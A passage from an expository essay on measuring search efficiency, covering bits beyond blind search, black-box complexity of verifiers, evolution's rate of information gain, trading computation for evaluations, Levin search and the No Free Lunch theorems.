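The remedy is to subtract the bits that blind search would achieve with the same number of queries. Bits beyond blind search are therefore the bits of optimization minus log2 Q, which for the example system is 15 − 9.97 = 5.03 bits. The same quantity can be written as a speed-up factor, 2^bits / Q, which is the number of blind guesses needed for an equally rare result divided by the number of queries used. The system's speed-up factor is about 33. Felsenstein's 124 bits are also bits beyond blind search, because they compare the number of tries random typing needs with the number the program needs.

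The correction also separates Yudkowsky's two minds, which both scored 40 bits per trillion operations. If each operation is one guess, the mind that gets 40 bits has a speed-up of 1.1, barely better than blind guessing. The mind that gets 80 bits has a speed-up of about 600 billion, which supports Yudkowsky's hunch about their design.

Bits beyond blind search can also be used to test whether a result was luck. A blind search with the same number of queries, Q, has at most a 1 in 2^k chance of scoring k or more bits beyond log2 Q, so its chance of scoring 10 or more is at most 1 in 1,024. A small score is weak evidence against luck, because blind search scores about 0.8 on average. With 1,000 samples, for example, it averages 10.8 bits, while log2 Q is 9.97.

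Some searches fail, so the measure has to allow for failure. Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, compares a searcher's average chance of success per query with that of random sampling. Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, explain that the total chance of success would be a poor way to compare algorithms, because they can take different numbers of steps. If a searcher always finds the hidden string on its 1,000th query, its average chance per query is 1,049 times that of random sampling, the same as the speed-up factor. If it finds the string in only half its runs, the ratio falls to 524, a loss of one bit.

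### Speed-ups in real laboratories

Materials scientists already measure speed-ups this way. In a self-driving lab, an algorithm chooses each experiment and a machine carries it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 published values of the "acceleration factor", the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the number the algorithm needs. The values range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, or 2.6 bits. In most cases the reference method was random sampling, but some studies used a regular grid, human experts or another algorithm, so the median isn't purely a comparison with blind search.

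A median of 2.6 bits is far below the 124 bits for Dawkins's program. The program compares every phrase with the answer, while a laboratory works from noisy measurements of materials whose best recipe nobody knows. But 2.6 bits is about a six-fold saving, which can still be very valuable when each experiment is slow or expensive.

The size of a speed-up depends on the target. In one study of the toughness of small structures, the algorithm needed 18 times fewer experiments than a grid search to reach the best result on the grid, and 56 times fewer to reach the best result the algorithm found within its time budget. Adesiji and colleagues also compared the quality of results after equal numbers of experiments. The algorithms' advantage over random sampling peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable variable, then shrank as the algorithms ran out of room to improve and random sampling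 caught up. A speed-up measured for one target and budget therefore can't be extended to harder targets without further evidence.

A blind search for a rare target also usually takes too many queries to run for comparison. A 40-bit target, for example, would take about a trillion. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022) provides ways to estimate active information from repeated runs of an algorithm, but these methods still need a model of what chance alone would produce. If that model is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the estimated speed-up is wrong by the same factor.

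### What the speed-up factor hides

Subtracting log2 Q corrects for the number of queries and for nothing else, so calculation between queries still goes uncounted.

The number of bits beyond blind search also depends on the baseline. Suppose a language model passes with one sample in 50, so it needs about 50 queries to produce the invented program that scored 900 bits against random typing. That is 894 bits beyond blind search if the baseline is random typing, but zero if the baseline is the model's own samples, because drawing samples and testing them is blind search from the model's distribution. If training makes each sample more likely to succeed, a model can therefore become far more dangerous while its bits beyond blind search stay at zero on that second baseline. The forecaster needs the success rate of a single sample as well as the speed-up. Even then, log2 N is only a guide to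 what real models will achieve with repeated attempts, since attempts can share the same mistakes and tasks differ in difficulty.

The speed-up factor also includes the effect of help from the verifier. In the match-count puzzle, the searcher that changes one position at a time has a speed-up of about 14,600. If the verifier also revealed which positions were right, a searcher could submit any string, switch all the wrong positions and finish in two queries, for a speed-up of 524,288. In the right-or-wrong version, a searcher can do no better than avoid repeating guesses, which roughly halves the average number of queries and gives a speed-up of 2. All three are searching for the same 20-bit string, and most of the difference comes from how much information the verifier provides.

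## How much one evaluation can reveal

Theorists compare verifiers by how few queries the best possible searcher would need with each one. They call this number the black-box complexity of a class of problems. It is the lowest expected number of queries that any searcher can achieve on the problem in the class that is hardest for that searcher, counting the query that first submits a best candidate. Doerr writes it as inf_A sup_f E[T(A, f)], where T(A, f) is the number of queries that searcher A uses on problem f.

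In the hidden-string puzzle, the class contains 1,048,576 problems, one for each string. A searcher that knows the answer is on a list of M candidates can try them in random order, so it needs at most (M + 1)/2 queries on average, whatever the verifier returns. Knowledge that shortens the list therefore lowers the complexity.

*Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization* (Droste, Jansen and Wegener, 2003) sets up this framework, which counts only queries. A lower bound therefore applies to every method that learns through queries alone. An upper bound doesn't guarantee a practical method, because a method that needs few queries may still need an enormous amount of computation.

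### A limit from counting answers

A searcher that makes no random choices is a decision tree. The first query is at the root, and each possible answer leads to its own second query. If the verifier has at most k different answers, there are at most k second queries and k² third queries. If any of S candidates could be the only best one, all S must appear in the tree, because the searcher has to submit whichever one is best. The tree must be deep enough to hold them all, and Droste and colleagues prove that the searcher needs at least ⌈log_k S⌉ − 1 queries on average, where the brackets mean rounding up.

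Doerr argues informally that a searcher needs about log2 S / log2 k answers to identify one of S candidates when each answer has k possible values. Identifying the candidate takes log2 S bits of information, and each answer carries at most log2 k bits.

Randomness doesn't get a searcher around this limit, as Andrew Yao showed in 1977. A searcher that makes random choices is equivalent to one that picks a decision tree at random and follows it. If every tree needs at least six queries on average when the hidden string is random, then a random choice among trees also needs at least six on average. Some string must take the searcher at least as many queries as its average over all strings, so its worst case is also at least six.

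### The puzzle solved

With right-or-wrong answers, k is 2 and the formula gives a minimum of 19 queries, but the true average is 524,288.5. The formula is so far off because this tree never branches. "Right" ends the search, so only "wrong" leads to another query, and each level of the tree holds one string. The hidden string is equally likely to be on any of the 1,048,576 levels, so the average is (1,048,576 + 1)/2.

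With match counts, a simple method needs at most 21 queries. The searcher submits any string, then changes one position at a time from left to right. It keeps each change if the count rises and reverses it if the count falls. After the first query and 20 changes, it has tested every position, and by then it has submitted the hidden string. On average, this takes 20 queries.

The formula's minimum for match counts is 4, since there are 21 possible answers and log_21 of 1,048,576 is 4.55. Filling the tree from the top gives a higher minimum. The first five levels can hold only 1, 21, 441, 9,261 and 194,481 strings, so most of the 1,048,576 strings cannot be found before the sixth query. The average number of queries is therefore at least about 5.8.

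| | Right or wrong | Match counts |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 524,288.5 on average | 21 at most |
| Bits of optimization | 20 | 20 |
| Bits per query | 0.00004 | 0.95 |
| Bits beyond blind search | 1.0 | 15.6 |
| Speed-up factor | 2 | about 50,000 |

The 25,000-fold gap in bits per query comes entirely from the verifier.

The limits also cap how much a better searcher could gain. With match counts, no searcher can average more than about 17.5 bits beyond blind search, so the simple method is within a factor of 3.6 of the best possible. With right-or-wrong answers, the limit is one bit, which even the most basic searcher reaches. A more capable AI model would do no better on that version unless it could learn about the string in some other way, such as by reading the verifier's code.

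An answer usually reveals less than the number of possible answers suggests, because some answers are more likely than others. The first match count could be anything from 0 to 20, and would reveal 4.4 bits if all the values were equally likely. Counts near 10 are far more common than counts near 0 or 20, so the average is 3.2 bits. The first right-or-wrong answer reveals 0.00002 bits on average, because it is almost certain to be "wrong".

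### Good, poor and misleading answers

Researchers have worked out the black-box complexity of many verifiers for strings of n positions. They mostly care about how it grows with n. Complexity "of order n" stays between two fixed positive multiples of n once n is large.

Problems whose answers are scored only as right or wrong, known as the Needle benchmark, are the worst case. They need (S + 1)/2 queries for S candidates, the most that any problem on those candidates can need. Careless scoring can turn a practical problem into a Needle. Droste and colleagues give the example of finding the shortest routes from one place to all the others. Each candidate is a tree of connections, scored by the total length of its routes. If only the connections in one tree exist, every other tree has an infinite total, so the score shows only whether a candidate is right or wrong. With ten places there are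 100 million trees, so the search takes about 50 million queries. If the verifier instead reports the distance to each place separately, Doerr gives a figure of n − 1 queries for n places, or nine in this example.

The opposite extreme is a verifier that gives the positions weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The searcher can work out exactly which positions are correct from their total weight, so it can submit any string, fix the wrong positions and finish with its second query.

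Finding a long hidden string from match counts (the OneMax benchmark) takes between about n/log2 n and 2n/log2 n queries, where n is the string's length. Doerr traces these results to work in the 1960s by Paul Erdős, Alfréd Rényi and others on coin-weighing puzzles. The method submits random strings, records their counts and then calculates which hidden string fits them all. For a million positions, the leading terms of the two bounds are roughly 50,000 and 100,000 queries, compared with a million for changing one position at a time. The upper figure is twice the lower one because a random string almost always has close to half its positions right. Its count therefore falls within a range of order √n, and specifying a value in that range takes only half as many bits as specifying one of all n + 1 possible counts.

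The LeadingOnes benchmark has the same number of possible answers, but each answer reveals less. Its verifier returns the number of correct positions before the first mistake. An answer of 7 shows that the first seven positions are right and the eighth is wrong, but gives no information about the rest. The searcher corrects the eighth position and submits the string again. Each later position has an even chance of being right already, so a query settles two positions on average. The search therefore takes an average of 11 queries for 20 positions, and about n/2 for a long string of n positions. If the searcher doesn't know the order in which the verifier checks the positions, the complexity rises to order n log log n, or to order n log n if the searcher also makes no random choices.

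Scores can also mislead. In the "trap" problem, the verifier returns the number of ones in the string, except that one hidden string, the target, gets a much higher score. A searcher that follows the score ends up at the string of all ones, which is usually far from the target. The best searcher ignores the score and tries strings in random order, as for Needle. Droste and colleagues note that typical search methods do much worse here than random guessing.

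In a unimodal problem, every string except the best has a neighbour that differs in one position and scores higher, so a searcher can never get stuck. Droste and colleagues proved that the class as a whole still needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, although many people had assumed such problems were easy. Their proof uses a long, winding hidden path on which each step scores slightly higher than the last, and shows that a searcher is unlikely to find a shortcut.

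A verifier that gives very coarse feedback can still make a search efficient. Suppose it checks guesses at a binary string of 20 positions and has three answers: "right", "exactly half right" and "neither". About 18% of strings are exactly half right, so the searcher finds one after about six guesses. It then changes the first position together with one other. If the result is still exactly half right, one of the two was right and the other wrong; otherwise, both were right or both were wrong. Repeating this with the first position and each of the others leaves two possible strings, and the whole search takes about 25 queries. For long strings of length n, Doerr reports a complexity of n plus a term of order √n.

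### Searchers with handicaps

Few real searchers use the answers this fully, so theorists also calculate the complexity for restricted searchers. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (Doerr and Lengler, 2015) collects the results for match counts. The comparisons in the last column are loose.

| What the searcher can do | Order of queries needed | A similar real search |
|---|---|---|
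| Anything | n/log n | An engineer who logs every test and works out what they jointly imply |
| See only how its candidates rank | n/log n | A writer whose editor puts the drafts in order but gives no marks |
| Remember one candidate and its score | n/log n | A researcher without a notebook |
| Remember one candidate and see only which of two is better | n | A company that tests each new web page against the current one |
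| Make random changes to one earlier candidate | n log n | Mutation without sexual reproduction |
| Mix two earlier candidates at random | at most n | Plant breeding |

A comparison of two candidates has three outcomes (better, equal or worse), so it reveals at most 1.6 bits. A ranking against all earlier candidates reveals more, because the hundredth candidate can land in any of about a hundred places. For match counts, a searcher that sees a full ranking therefore needs at most a constant factor more queries than one that sees the exact counts. For the verifier with weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, a single exact total reveals the whole string, but Doerr reports that a searcher that sees only rankings needs more than n − 1 queries. Human judges who choose the better of two answers, as in some training of AI models, also provide comparisons rather than exact scores.

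An "unbiased" searcher builds new candidates from old ones by methods that treat all positions alike, and zeros and ones alike. It can change three random positions, for example, but it can't choose to change the third position in particular. The earlier searcher that changed one random position at a time is unbiased. Starting from an entirely wrong string, it needed 72 queries, while the left-to-right method needs 21. Most of the extra queries come at the end, because when only one of 20 positions is wrong, a random change hits it once in 20 tries on average.

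A searcher that can only make random changes to one earlier string needs at least order n log n queries on any problem with a single best string. This holds even if it knows the answer, because it cannot query a string of its choice directly. On LeadingOnes it needs order n² queries. If it can also combine two earlier strings, it needs at most order n log n, because it can use the positions where the two strings differ to record what remains to be tested.

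Droste and colleagues conjectured that a searcher with memory for only one string and its score would need order n log n queries for match counts. Later work proved that order n/log n is enough, because the searcher can store information in part of each string it submits. Doerr and Lengler show that if the searcher also sees only comparisons between scores, it needs order n queries, more than under either restriction alone.

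On other problems, a short memory slows the search much more. Doerr describes a class in which querying each of two known strings reveals half of a clue to the target. A searcher that remembers both results finishes in three queries, but one that can remember only one needs exponentially many. An AI agent could face the same difficulty if it has to drop an early test result from its working memory before it runs a later test.

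Many search methods discard every candidate except the highest scorers. On problems like the three-answer puzzle, this works badly for a searcher that keeps one string and makes random changes to it. It can't use the "neither" results to work out the answer, so it has to wait for a change that happens to correct every wrong position at once. Such searchers may also be unable to restart after a bad beginning, since a fresh start usually scores worse than what they already have. Doerr and Lengler therefore distinguish the average number of queries from the number that gives, say, a 90% chance of success. Without restarts the two can differ exponentially, because a few stuck runs dominate the average. Restarting avoids this. If a searcher always has at least a 50% chance of success within 1,000 queries, repeated attempts bring its average to 2,000 at most.

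**Parallel queries.** A laboratory may test hundreds of samples in one batch, and a company may run thousands of AI agents that share nothing until they finish. If a searcher that makes random changes must submit λ strings at a time and receives only match counts, it needs on the order of λn/log λ + n log n queries in total. For large batches, the number of rounds is roughly inversely proportional to log λ, so going from a thousand strings per round to a million roughly halves the rounds but takes 500 times as many queries. Batching makes little difference to the unrestricted searcher, because it can send all its random strings in one batch, calculate the answer and submit it in a second round. How well a search runs in parallel therefore depends partly on how much the searcher can infer from unremarkable results.

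### Information received and optimization achieved

A searcher can gain information without finding better candidates. In the three-answer puzzle, the searcher's best string is exactly half right for almost the whole search, and a half-right string scores 2.5 bits. The searcher steadily learns more about the hidden string during that time, but the score jumps to 20 bits only with the last query. An observer who tracked only the best result so far would see no progress until the search was over.

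John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* gives the answer as "arbitrarily many" and uses a lock to explain why. If the first part of an action matches a secret key, the world copies the rest of the action to the target, however long it is. Similarly, someone who learns a bank password gains far more control over the world than the password's length would suggest.

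Suppose a machine has a hidden one-bit key and a display of 1,000 random bits. The operator enters 1,001 bits. If the first matches the key, the machine copies the other 1,000 to the display. Otherwise the display stays the same. An operator who has seen the key can always set the display, which removes all 1,000 bits of uncertainty about it. An operator who hasn't seen the key succeeds half the time and removes about 500 bits. Seeing that one bit therefore adds about 500 bits of control, and it would add more if the display were longer.

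This is consistent with a theorem in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 1999), though it seems to contradict it. Under the theorem, each bit of information a controller gathers can reduce a system's entropy, or uncertainty, by at most one bit more than is possible without information. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains that "possible without information" means the best a blind controller could do from any starting conditions, including the easiest. If the hidden bit were always 1, a blind operator could also remove all 1,000 bits. The limit for an operator who sees one bit is therefore 1,001, and the machine stays below it.

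A related theorem in *Do-Divergence* uses a stricter baseline, the same mix of actions chosen without looking. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the results with and without looking can't exceed the information the actions carry about the observations. The post applies this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules into one half of a box by opening and closing a door. The demon needs at least n bits of observation to sort n molecules. The machine's operator gets the display right every time by looking and half the time without looking, a divergence of exactly one bit.

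One bit of observation can count as 500 bits or as one bit in the same machine, depending on the comparison. The one-bit figure measures how much the observation improved the odds, while the 500-bit figure includes the work of whoever built the machine to obey anyone with the key. Readers of the lock post similarly objected that stealing the password to a rich player's account in an online game is useful only to someone who already knows the game. According to the post, a full description of the world's rules does contain more bits than the key can unlock, but regular rules can have a very short description.

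The optimization gained from each observed bit can vary even within one small game. In an example from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a computer picks a random five-bit string and the player enters another. If the strings match, the computer outputs five zeros. Otherwise it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. With no information, the best choice leaves 4.94 bits of uncertainty. Seeing the first bit of the computer's string reduces this to 4.85, seeing two reduces it to 4.63, seeing four reduces it to 2.83, and seeing all five reduces it to zero. The first bit therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.09 bits and the fifth by 2.83. A player who saw all five bits but entered the opposite string would gain nothing from them.

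### Bits per generation in evolution

Natural selection is a search in which the verifier's output is whether an organism survives and breeds. If half of each generation's offspring fail to breed, selection halves the possibilities once per generation, which suggests a gain of one bit. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky argued that a mammalian gene pool can acquire at most one bit per generation and that sexual reproduction doesn't raise the limit. He puts the rate of copying errors in mammals at about one per hundred million DNA bases per generation, and selection has to use much of that bit to remove the harmful ones before it can add anything.

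The physicist David MacKay reached a different conclusion in 1999. According to his abstract, as quoted in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), a species gains about one bit per generation through mutation alone. If its members also recombine their genes, the gain is of order √G, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, that would be of order 10,000 bits per generation.

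The match-count puzzle shows where the square root comes from. A genome might have 10,000 positions, 60% of them right, with fitness equal to the number of right positions. If the fitter half of the offspring survive, average fitness rises by about 0.8 standard deviations.

- With mutation alone, siblings differ only by their new mutations. Four mutations each give a standard deviation of 2 positions, so selection adds 1.6. But mutations hit right positions more often than wrong ones, which costs 0.8 on average. The net gain is 0.8 positions, and more mutations would make it smaller.
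- With recombination, two unrelated parents differ at about 4,800 positions, and each child inherits a random mixture. The standard deviation is now 35 positions, so selection adds about 28. Mixing costs nothing on average, because a typical child is as fit as the average of its parents.

The spread between siblings grows with the square root of the number of positions at which their parents differ, and so with √G. Selection is equally intense with and without recombination, but recombination produces much more variation for selection to act on.

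How many bits of optimization these positions are worth depends on the comparison group. Relative to random genomes, one more correct position is worth about 0.6 bits when 60% are already correct, so 28 positions are worth about 16 bits. A survivor from the fitter half of its siblings is still only a one-bit result relative to those siblings.

The calculation assumes that each position contributes to fitness independently and that the parents differ widely. Recombination helps less if genes work only in particular combinations, which mixing can break up, or if selection has already made the population uniform. Worden argued in 1995 for a much lower limit, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. His limit applies to the genetic information expressed in one part of an organism and depends on the selection pressure on that part. MacKay's figure covers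 a whole genome, so at least some of the disagreement arises because they measure different things.

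## Exchanging computation for evaluations

Black-box complexity leaves out the computation between queries, which can take impractically long even when there are few queries. Droste and colleagues illustrate this with the maximum-clique problem.

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, some know each other and some don't. A clique is a set of people who all know one another, and the task is to find the largest one. The searcher submits a set of people, and the verifier returns its size if it is a clique and zero if it isn't. There are about 10^30 possible sets, but the searcher can start by submitting all 4,950 pairs. A pair scores 2 if the two people know each other and 0 if they don't, so these queries reveal who knows whom. The searcher can then work out the largest clique without the verifier and submit it as query 4,951. For n people, this method takes n(n − 1)/2 + 1 queries.

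The calculation is the hard part. Good algorithms rule out most sets without examining them and can usually solve the problem for 100 people, but the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially with n. Going from 100 to 200 people roughly quadruples the number of queries and squares the number of possible sets. Doerr notes that an algorithm whose running time grew no faster than some fixed power of n would prove that P = NP, which means that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists think this is false. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, describe the question as still open in late November 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs about a related mathematical question. If the majority is right, the ratio of computation to queries in this problem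 grows without limit as n increases.

The gap is even wider if the searcher knows from the start who knows whom. The class then contains only one problem, so its black-box complexity is one query, no matter how long the answer takes to compute.

### A time limit between queries

Droste and colleagues proposed a time-restricted model, in which the searcher may spend only polynomial time choosing each query. Unless P = NP, this rules out the method for cliques. They pointed out that it doesn't rule out similar methods for easier problems, such as pairing off as many people as possible when the people in each pair must know each other and nobody can be in two pairs. The searcher can again learn who knows whom and then run a polynomial-time algorithm designed for this task. Droste and colleagues wanted to study general methods such as evolutionary algorithms, so they also considered limiting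 how many earlier results a searcher may keep.

A forecaster has no reason to exclude a searcher that learns the details of a problem and then solves it, since that is a valid way to search. Doerr's objection that the time limit mixes different measures of complexity matters more here. A searcher that needs more time to calculate could submit useless queries just to get it, and the number of queries would then partly measure computation. Reporting queries and computation separately is clearer.

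### Fitting a model to the results

Bayesian optimization uses computation to save queries by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. It is the most widely used way to choose the next experiment in self-driving labs, according to *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025). The procedure is a loop:

1. Run a few experiments to get started.
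2. Fit a model that predicts the score of every untested candidate and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Choose a candidate by a rule that favours both high predictions and high uncertainty.
4. Run that experiment, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Suppose the model predicts a strength of 70 for one recipe, with a standard deviation of 2, and 65 for another, with a standard deviation of 10. A common rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the prediction. With a multiple of two, the totals are 74 and 85, so the lab tests the second recipe. If the result is poor, the model also lowers its predictions for similar recipes, so one experiment provides information about many candidates. This works only if similar candidates tend to have similar scores. It would not help with the right-or-wrong version of the hidden-string puzzle.

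Fitting a Gaussian process, the standard model for this purpose, to N results takes on the order of N³ operations. For 1,000 results that is about a billion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. A million results take about 10^18 operations, so the method suits searches with few, resource-intensive queries.

One of the largest savings that Adesiji and colleagues describe came in a search for palladium-film recipes, where Bayesian optimization took 100 steps to match what random sampling achieved in 10,000. However, each step was a calculation with a model built from earlier measurements, so the saving might have been smaller with real films. In a physical test on solar-cell films, Bayesian optimization found, within 85 sets of conditions, four times as many high-performing films as a method that spread its experiments evenly.

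*Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* extends Bayesian optimisation to experiments with several stages, where the algorithm can use measurements taken partway through to choose the next step. A query may be only part of an experiment, so two searches with the same number of queries may involve very different amounts of laboratory work.

### What a gradient is worth

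A gradient shows how fast the score would change with each adjustable number in the candidate. A search method that uses only scores could estimate it by changing each number slightly in turn, which takes d + 1 queries for d numbers. If a computer can differentiate the objective function, a single calculation gives the whole gradient, typically using a few times as much compute as calculating the score once. For a neural network with a billion adjustable numbers, that replaces about a billion queries. This calculation isn't possible for an experiment on living cells, or for a test that a program either passes or fails.

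A gradient has d numbers but may contain very little useful information. *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (Braun, Guzmán and Pokutta, 2014) constructs problems in which each answer provides at most two useful bits on average. The construction starts with a hidden random string. The searcher guesses the values at some positions, in any order, and learns where the first mistake is. As on the LeadingOnes benchmark, each answer settles at most two positions on average.

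Braun and colleagues then construct convex functions (bowl-shaped, with no false low points) whose gradients give no more information than these answers. When the candidates fill an n-dimensional box, finding the minimum to a given accuracy takes a number of queries at least proportional to n, even though every answer contains n numbers.

*Tight Lower Bounds for Binary First-Order Oracles for Convex Optimization* (Basu, Kerger and Molinaro, 2025) studies searchers that receive such answers one bit at a time. The searcher must find a point in a hidden convex region with d dimensions. The region lies inside a box of half-width R and, if it isn't empty, contains a cube of half-width ρ. When the searcher submits a point outside the region, the full answer is the direction of a flat boundary between the point and the region. This direction consists of d numbers and serves much the same purpose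 as a gradient. With full answers, the search takes on the order of d log(R/ρ) queries. If each query returns only one chosen bit of one chosen number, the search takes at least on the order of d² log(R/ρ) queries, which in 100 dimensions is about 100 times as many, ignoring constant factors.

The best earlier lower bound grew only slightly faster than d, so a method that requested only the useful bits was still possible. Basu and colleagues ruled out such a method for two kinds of one-bit question. In the second kind, the searcher names a direction and learns whether it points broadly the same way as the hidden one. They did not rule it out for arbitrary yes-or-no questions, and the corresponding problem for unconstrained minimization is also still open.

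The result is consistent with the two-bit limit. In the simplest functions that Braun and colleagues use, only one number in each gradient is nonzero. A searcher that receives the numbers one at a time may have to query most of them before it finds the nonzero one.

### Reading the problem instead of testing it

A searcher can also save queries by reading the problem's description. Droste and colleagues note that even the right-or-wrong puzzle then becomes trivial, because the description contains the answer.

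*The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) gives a less obvious example, in which the searcher looks for a program that generates a known sequence of numbers. The searcher knows the program's structure but has to fill in some blanks, and every wrong combination scores zero. With 20 blanks, a searcher that uses only the scores needs at least 524,288.5 queries on average, the same number as in the right-or-wrong puzzle. But the blanks encode the digits of a binary number, which the searcher can calculate from the first term of the sequence with a few arithmetic operations per blank.

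The difficulty of searching by score depends on the coupling width, Silva's term for the number of blanks that must change together before the score changes. In a related family of problems with 20 blanks, the best searcher needs an average of 11 queries if the width is 1, 63 if it is 5, 1,024 if it is 10 and 524,288.5 if it is 20.

Knowledge of a problem's structure can reduce the coupling width, but the benefit is limited. Silva proves that, under fairly strict conditions, each bit of structure built into a search by score at most halves the number of candidates left to test.

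Reading the data gets around this limit but doesn't work for every problem. Some functions appear to be easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and websites use them to scramble stored passwords. Someone who can read both the login code and the scrambled password still has to guess the original. Silva shows that if such one-way functions exist, every polynomial-time method fails to find almost all the programs in some family, even though each program is short and fast. Silva's system combines reading with searching by score. It found programs for 61% of 3,914 test sequences, but many of the sequences were duplicates, and it solved only 29% of the distinct ones.

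Access to a problem's description can matter as much as the searcher's ability. A test that lets an AI model run a program but not read its code may greatly underestimate what the model could find by reading the code.

### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method with a guarantee on total computation, including the computation used to check answers. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, introduces the idea with two algorithms. If a computer alternates between them, it takes at most twice as long as the faster one alone. Levin search divides the computer's time among all possible programs. A program that is l bits long gets a fraction 2^−l of the time, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. The programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another, which ensures that the fractions add up to at most 1. A verifier checks every output, and the search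 stops at the first correct one.

Levin search can solve a problem without anyone knowing in advance which program will work. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that if some program of length l solves the problem, the search takes at most 2^l times as long as that program needs to run and have its answer checked. A 10-bit program, for example, gets 1/1,024 of the computer's time, so it takes 1,024 times as long.

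A real computer can run the programs one after another with a small total budget, doubling the budget and starting again until one succeeds. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, calculates that this adds a factor of 2. That calculation assumes the final budget is exactly as large as needed, but it may be almost twice as large, so the safe figure is 4.

The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so theorists call it a constant. For a program of 100 bits, about as long as a 12-letter word, the factor is about 10^30. If that program solves the problem in one second, Levin search could take 4 × 10^22 years. Hutter designed a variant that replaces this factor with 5 when the program's correctness and speed can be proved. But the variant adds a fixed delay that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, which Hutter concedes is enormous.

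Levin search is close to a blind search for programs, so it becomes practical only with a better baseline distribution. Chedid describes Ray Solomonoff's 1985 proposal to let new programs call solutions to earlier problems. If this shortens a 100-bit program to 20 bits, the search's slowdown factor falls from about 10^30 to about a million.

A later method, Levin tree search, replaces program length with a learned policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next step. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) shows that the search examines at most 1 + s/p positions before it reaches a solution, where s is the number of steps in the solution and p is the probability the policy gives to the whole sequence. For a 20-step solution, this limit is about 21 million positions if the policy gives each correct step a 50% chance, and 165 if it gives each a 90%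 chance.

Orseau and colleagues trained a policy that solves the Rubik's cube after examining a few hundred positions, whereas earlier machine-learning methods needed hundreds of thousands. These counts exclude the computation used to train the policy and run it at each position. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the same search to a language model's reasoning steps, with a limit on the number of calls to the model.

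### Sequential and parallel effort

Levin search can use a huge number of computers at once, because the programs run independently. The clique searcher can also submit all 4,950 pairs in one batch. Bayesian optimization benefits less from extra machines, since each choice depends on earlier results. In the right-or-wrong puzzle, choosing every query in advance does no harm, because a wrong guess gives almost no guidance about what to try next.

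Suppose a search has 1,000 steps of equal length, and 100 of them have to run one after another. However many machines share the work, the search takes at least as long as those 100 steps, so it can run at most ten times as fast as on one machine.

In 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion (The New York Times, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*). If every agent worked throughout, the total was 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent. But that doesn't mean one agent could have solved the problem in 100 years, or that 880,000 agents could have solved it in an hour.

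Checking takes time too. Verifying the proof with the Lean proof checker took another 17 hours, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. That is slow for a software test but fast compared with experiments that take weeks.

### When extra computation pays

The more a query costs, the more computation it is worth using to avoid it. Suppose careful planning cuts the number of queries by a factor of s, and each query costs c to plan and v to evaluate. Planning then saves money if c is less than (s − 1) × v. With the median saving in self-driving labs, a factor of 6, it is worth spending up to $5,000 to plan a $1,000 experiment. For a software test that costs a tenth of a cent, the limit is half a cent, and it may be better just to test more candidates. The same formula works for hours if planning and evaluation happen one after another.

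Cheaper computation lowers the cost of some searches much more than others. If a query uses $10 of computation and a $1,000 experiment, halving the price of computation lowers the total cost by 0.5%, but if the experiment is replaced by a one-cent software test, the total falls by almost half. A forecast based on falling computing costs is therefore much more relevant to finding software flaws than to anything that requires slow laboratory work.

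The binding limit on a search is the resource that runs out first, and it differs between the five measures of effort.

| Measure | When it is the binding limit | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Each evaluation is slow or expensive, as in a laboratory | Calculation between queries, which can grow exponentially in the clique problem, and help from gradients or a readable description |
| Samples | A developer caps the number of attempts, or a person has to review each one | The length of each attempt and the number of tests within it |
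| Operations | Checking is cheap and computers are scarce, as in Levin search | The cost of experiments, and whether the work can run in parallel; a count for one search also omits earlier training |
| Money | The searcher can buy more computation and more experiments, but has a fixed budget | Changes in price, and delays that no payment can shorten |
| Elapsed time | There is a deadline, or each step depends on the one before | The number of machines at work, such as the 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem |

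## Why no efficiency figure holds for all problems

Changing one position at a time works very well when the verifier returns match counts, but no better than guessing when it returns only "right" or "wrong". A forecaster might still hope that some searchers do better on average across many problems. Many people have held similar views, including Goldberg, who argued that evolutionary algorithms do well on a wider range of problems than traditional methods (described in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, 2026).

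Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no searcher is better if the average covers every possible objective function. For any two searchers a and b,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

Here f is an objective function, m is the number of different candidates evaluated, and d is a particular sequence of m scores. P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that searcher a gets that sequence when searching f. The sum is over every possible f, meaning every way of giving each candidate a score from a finite set.

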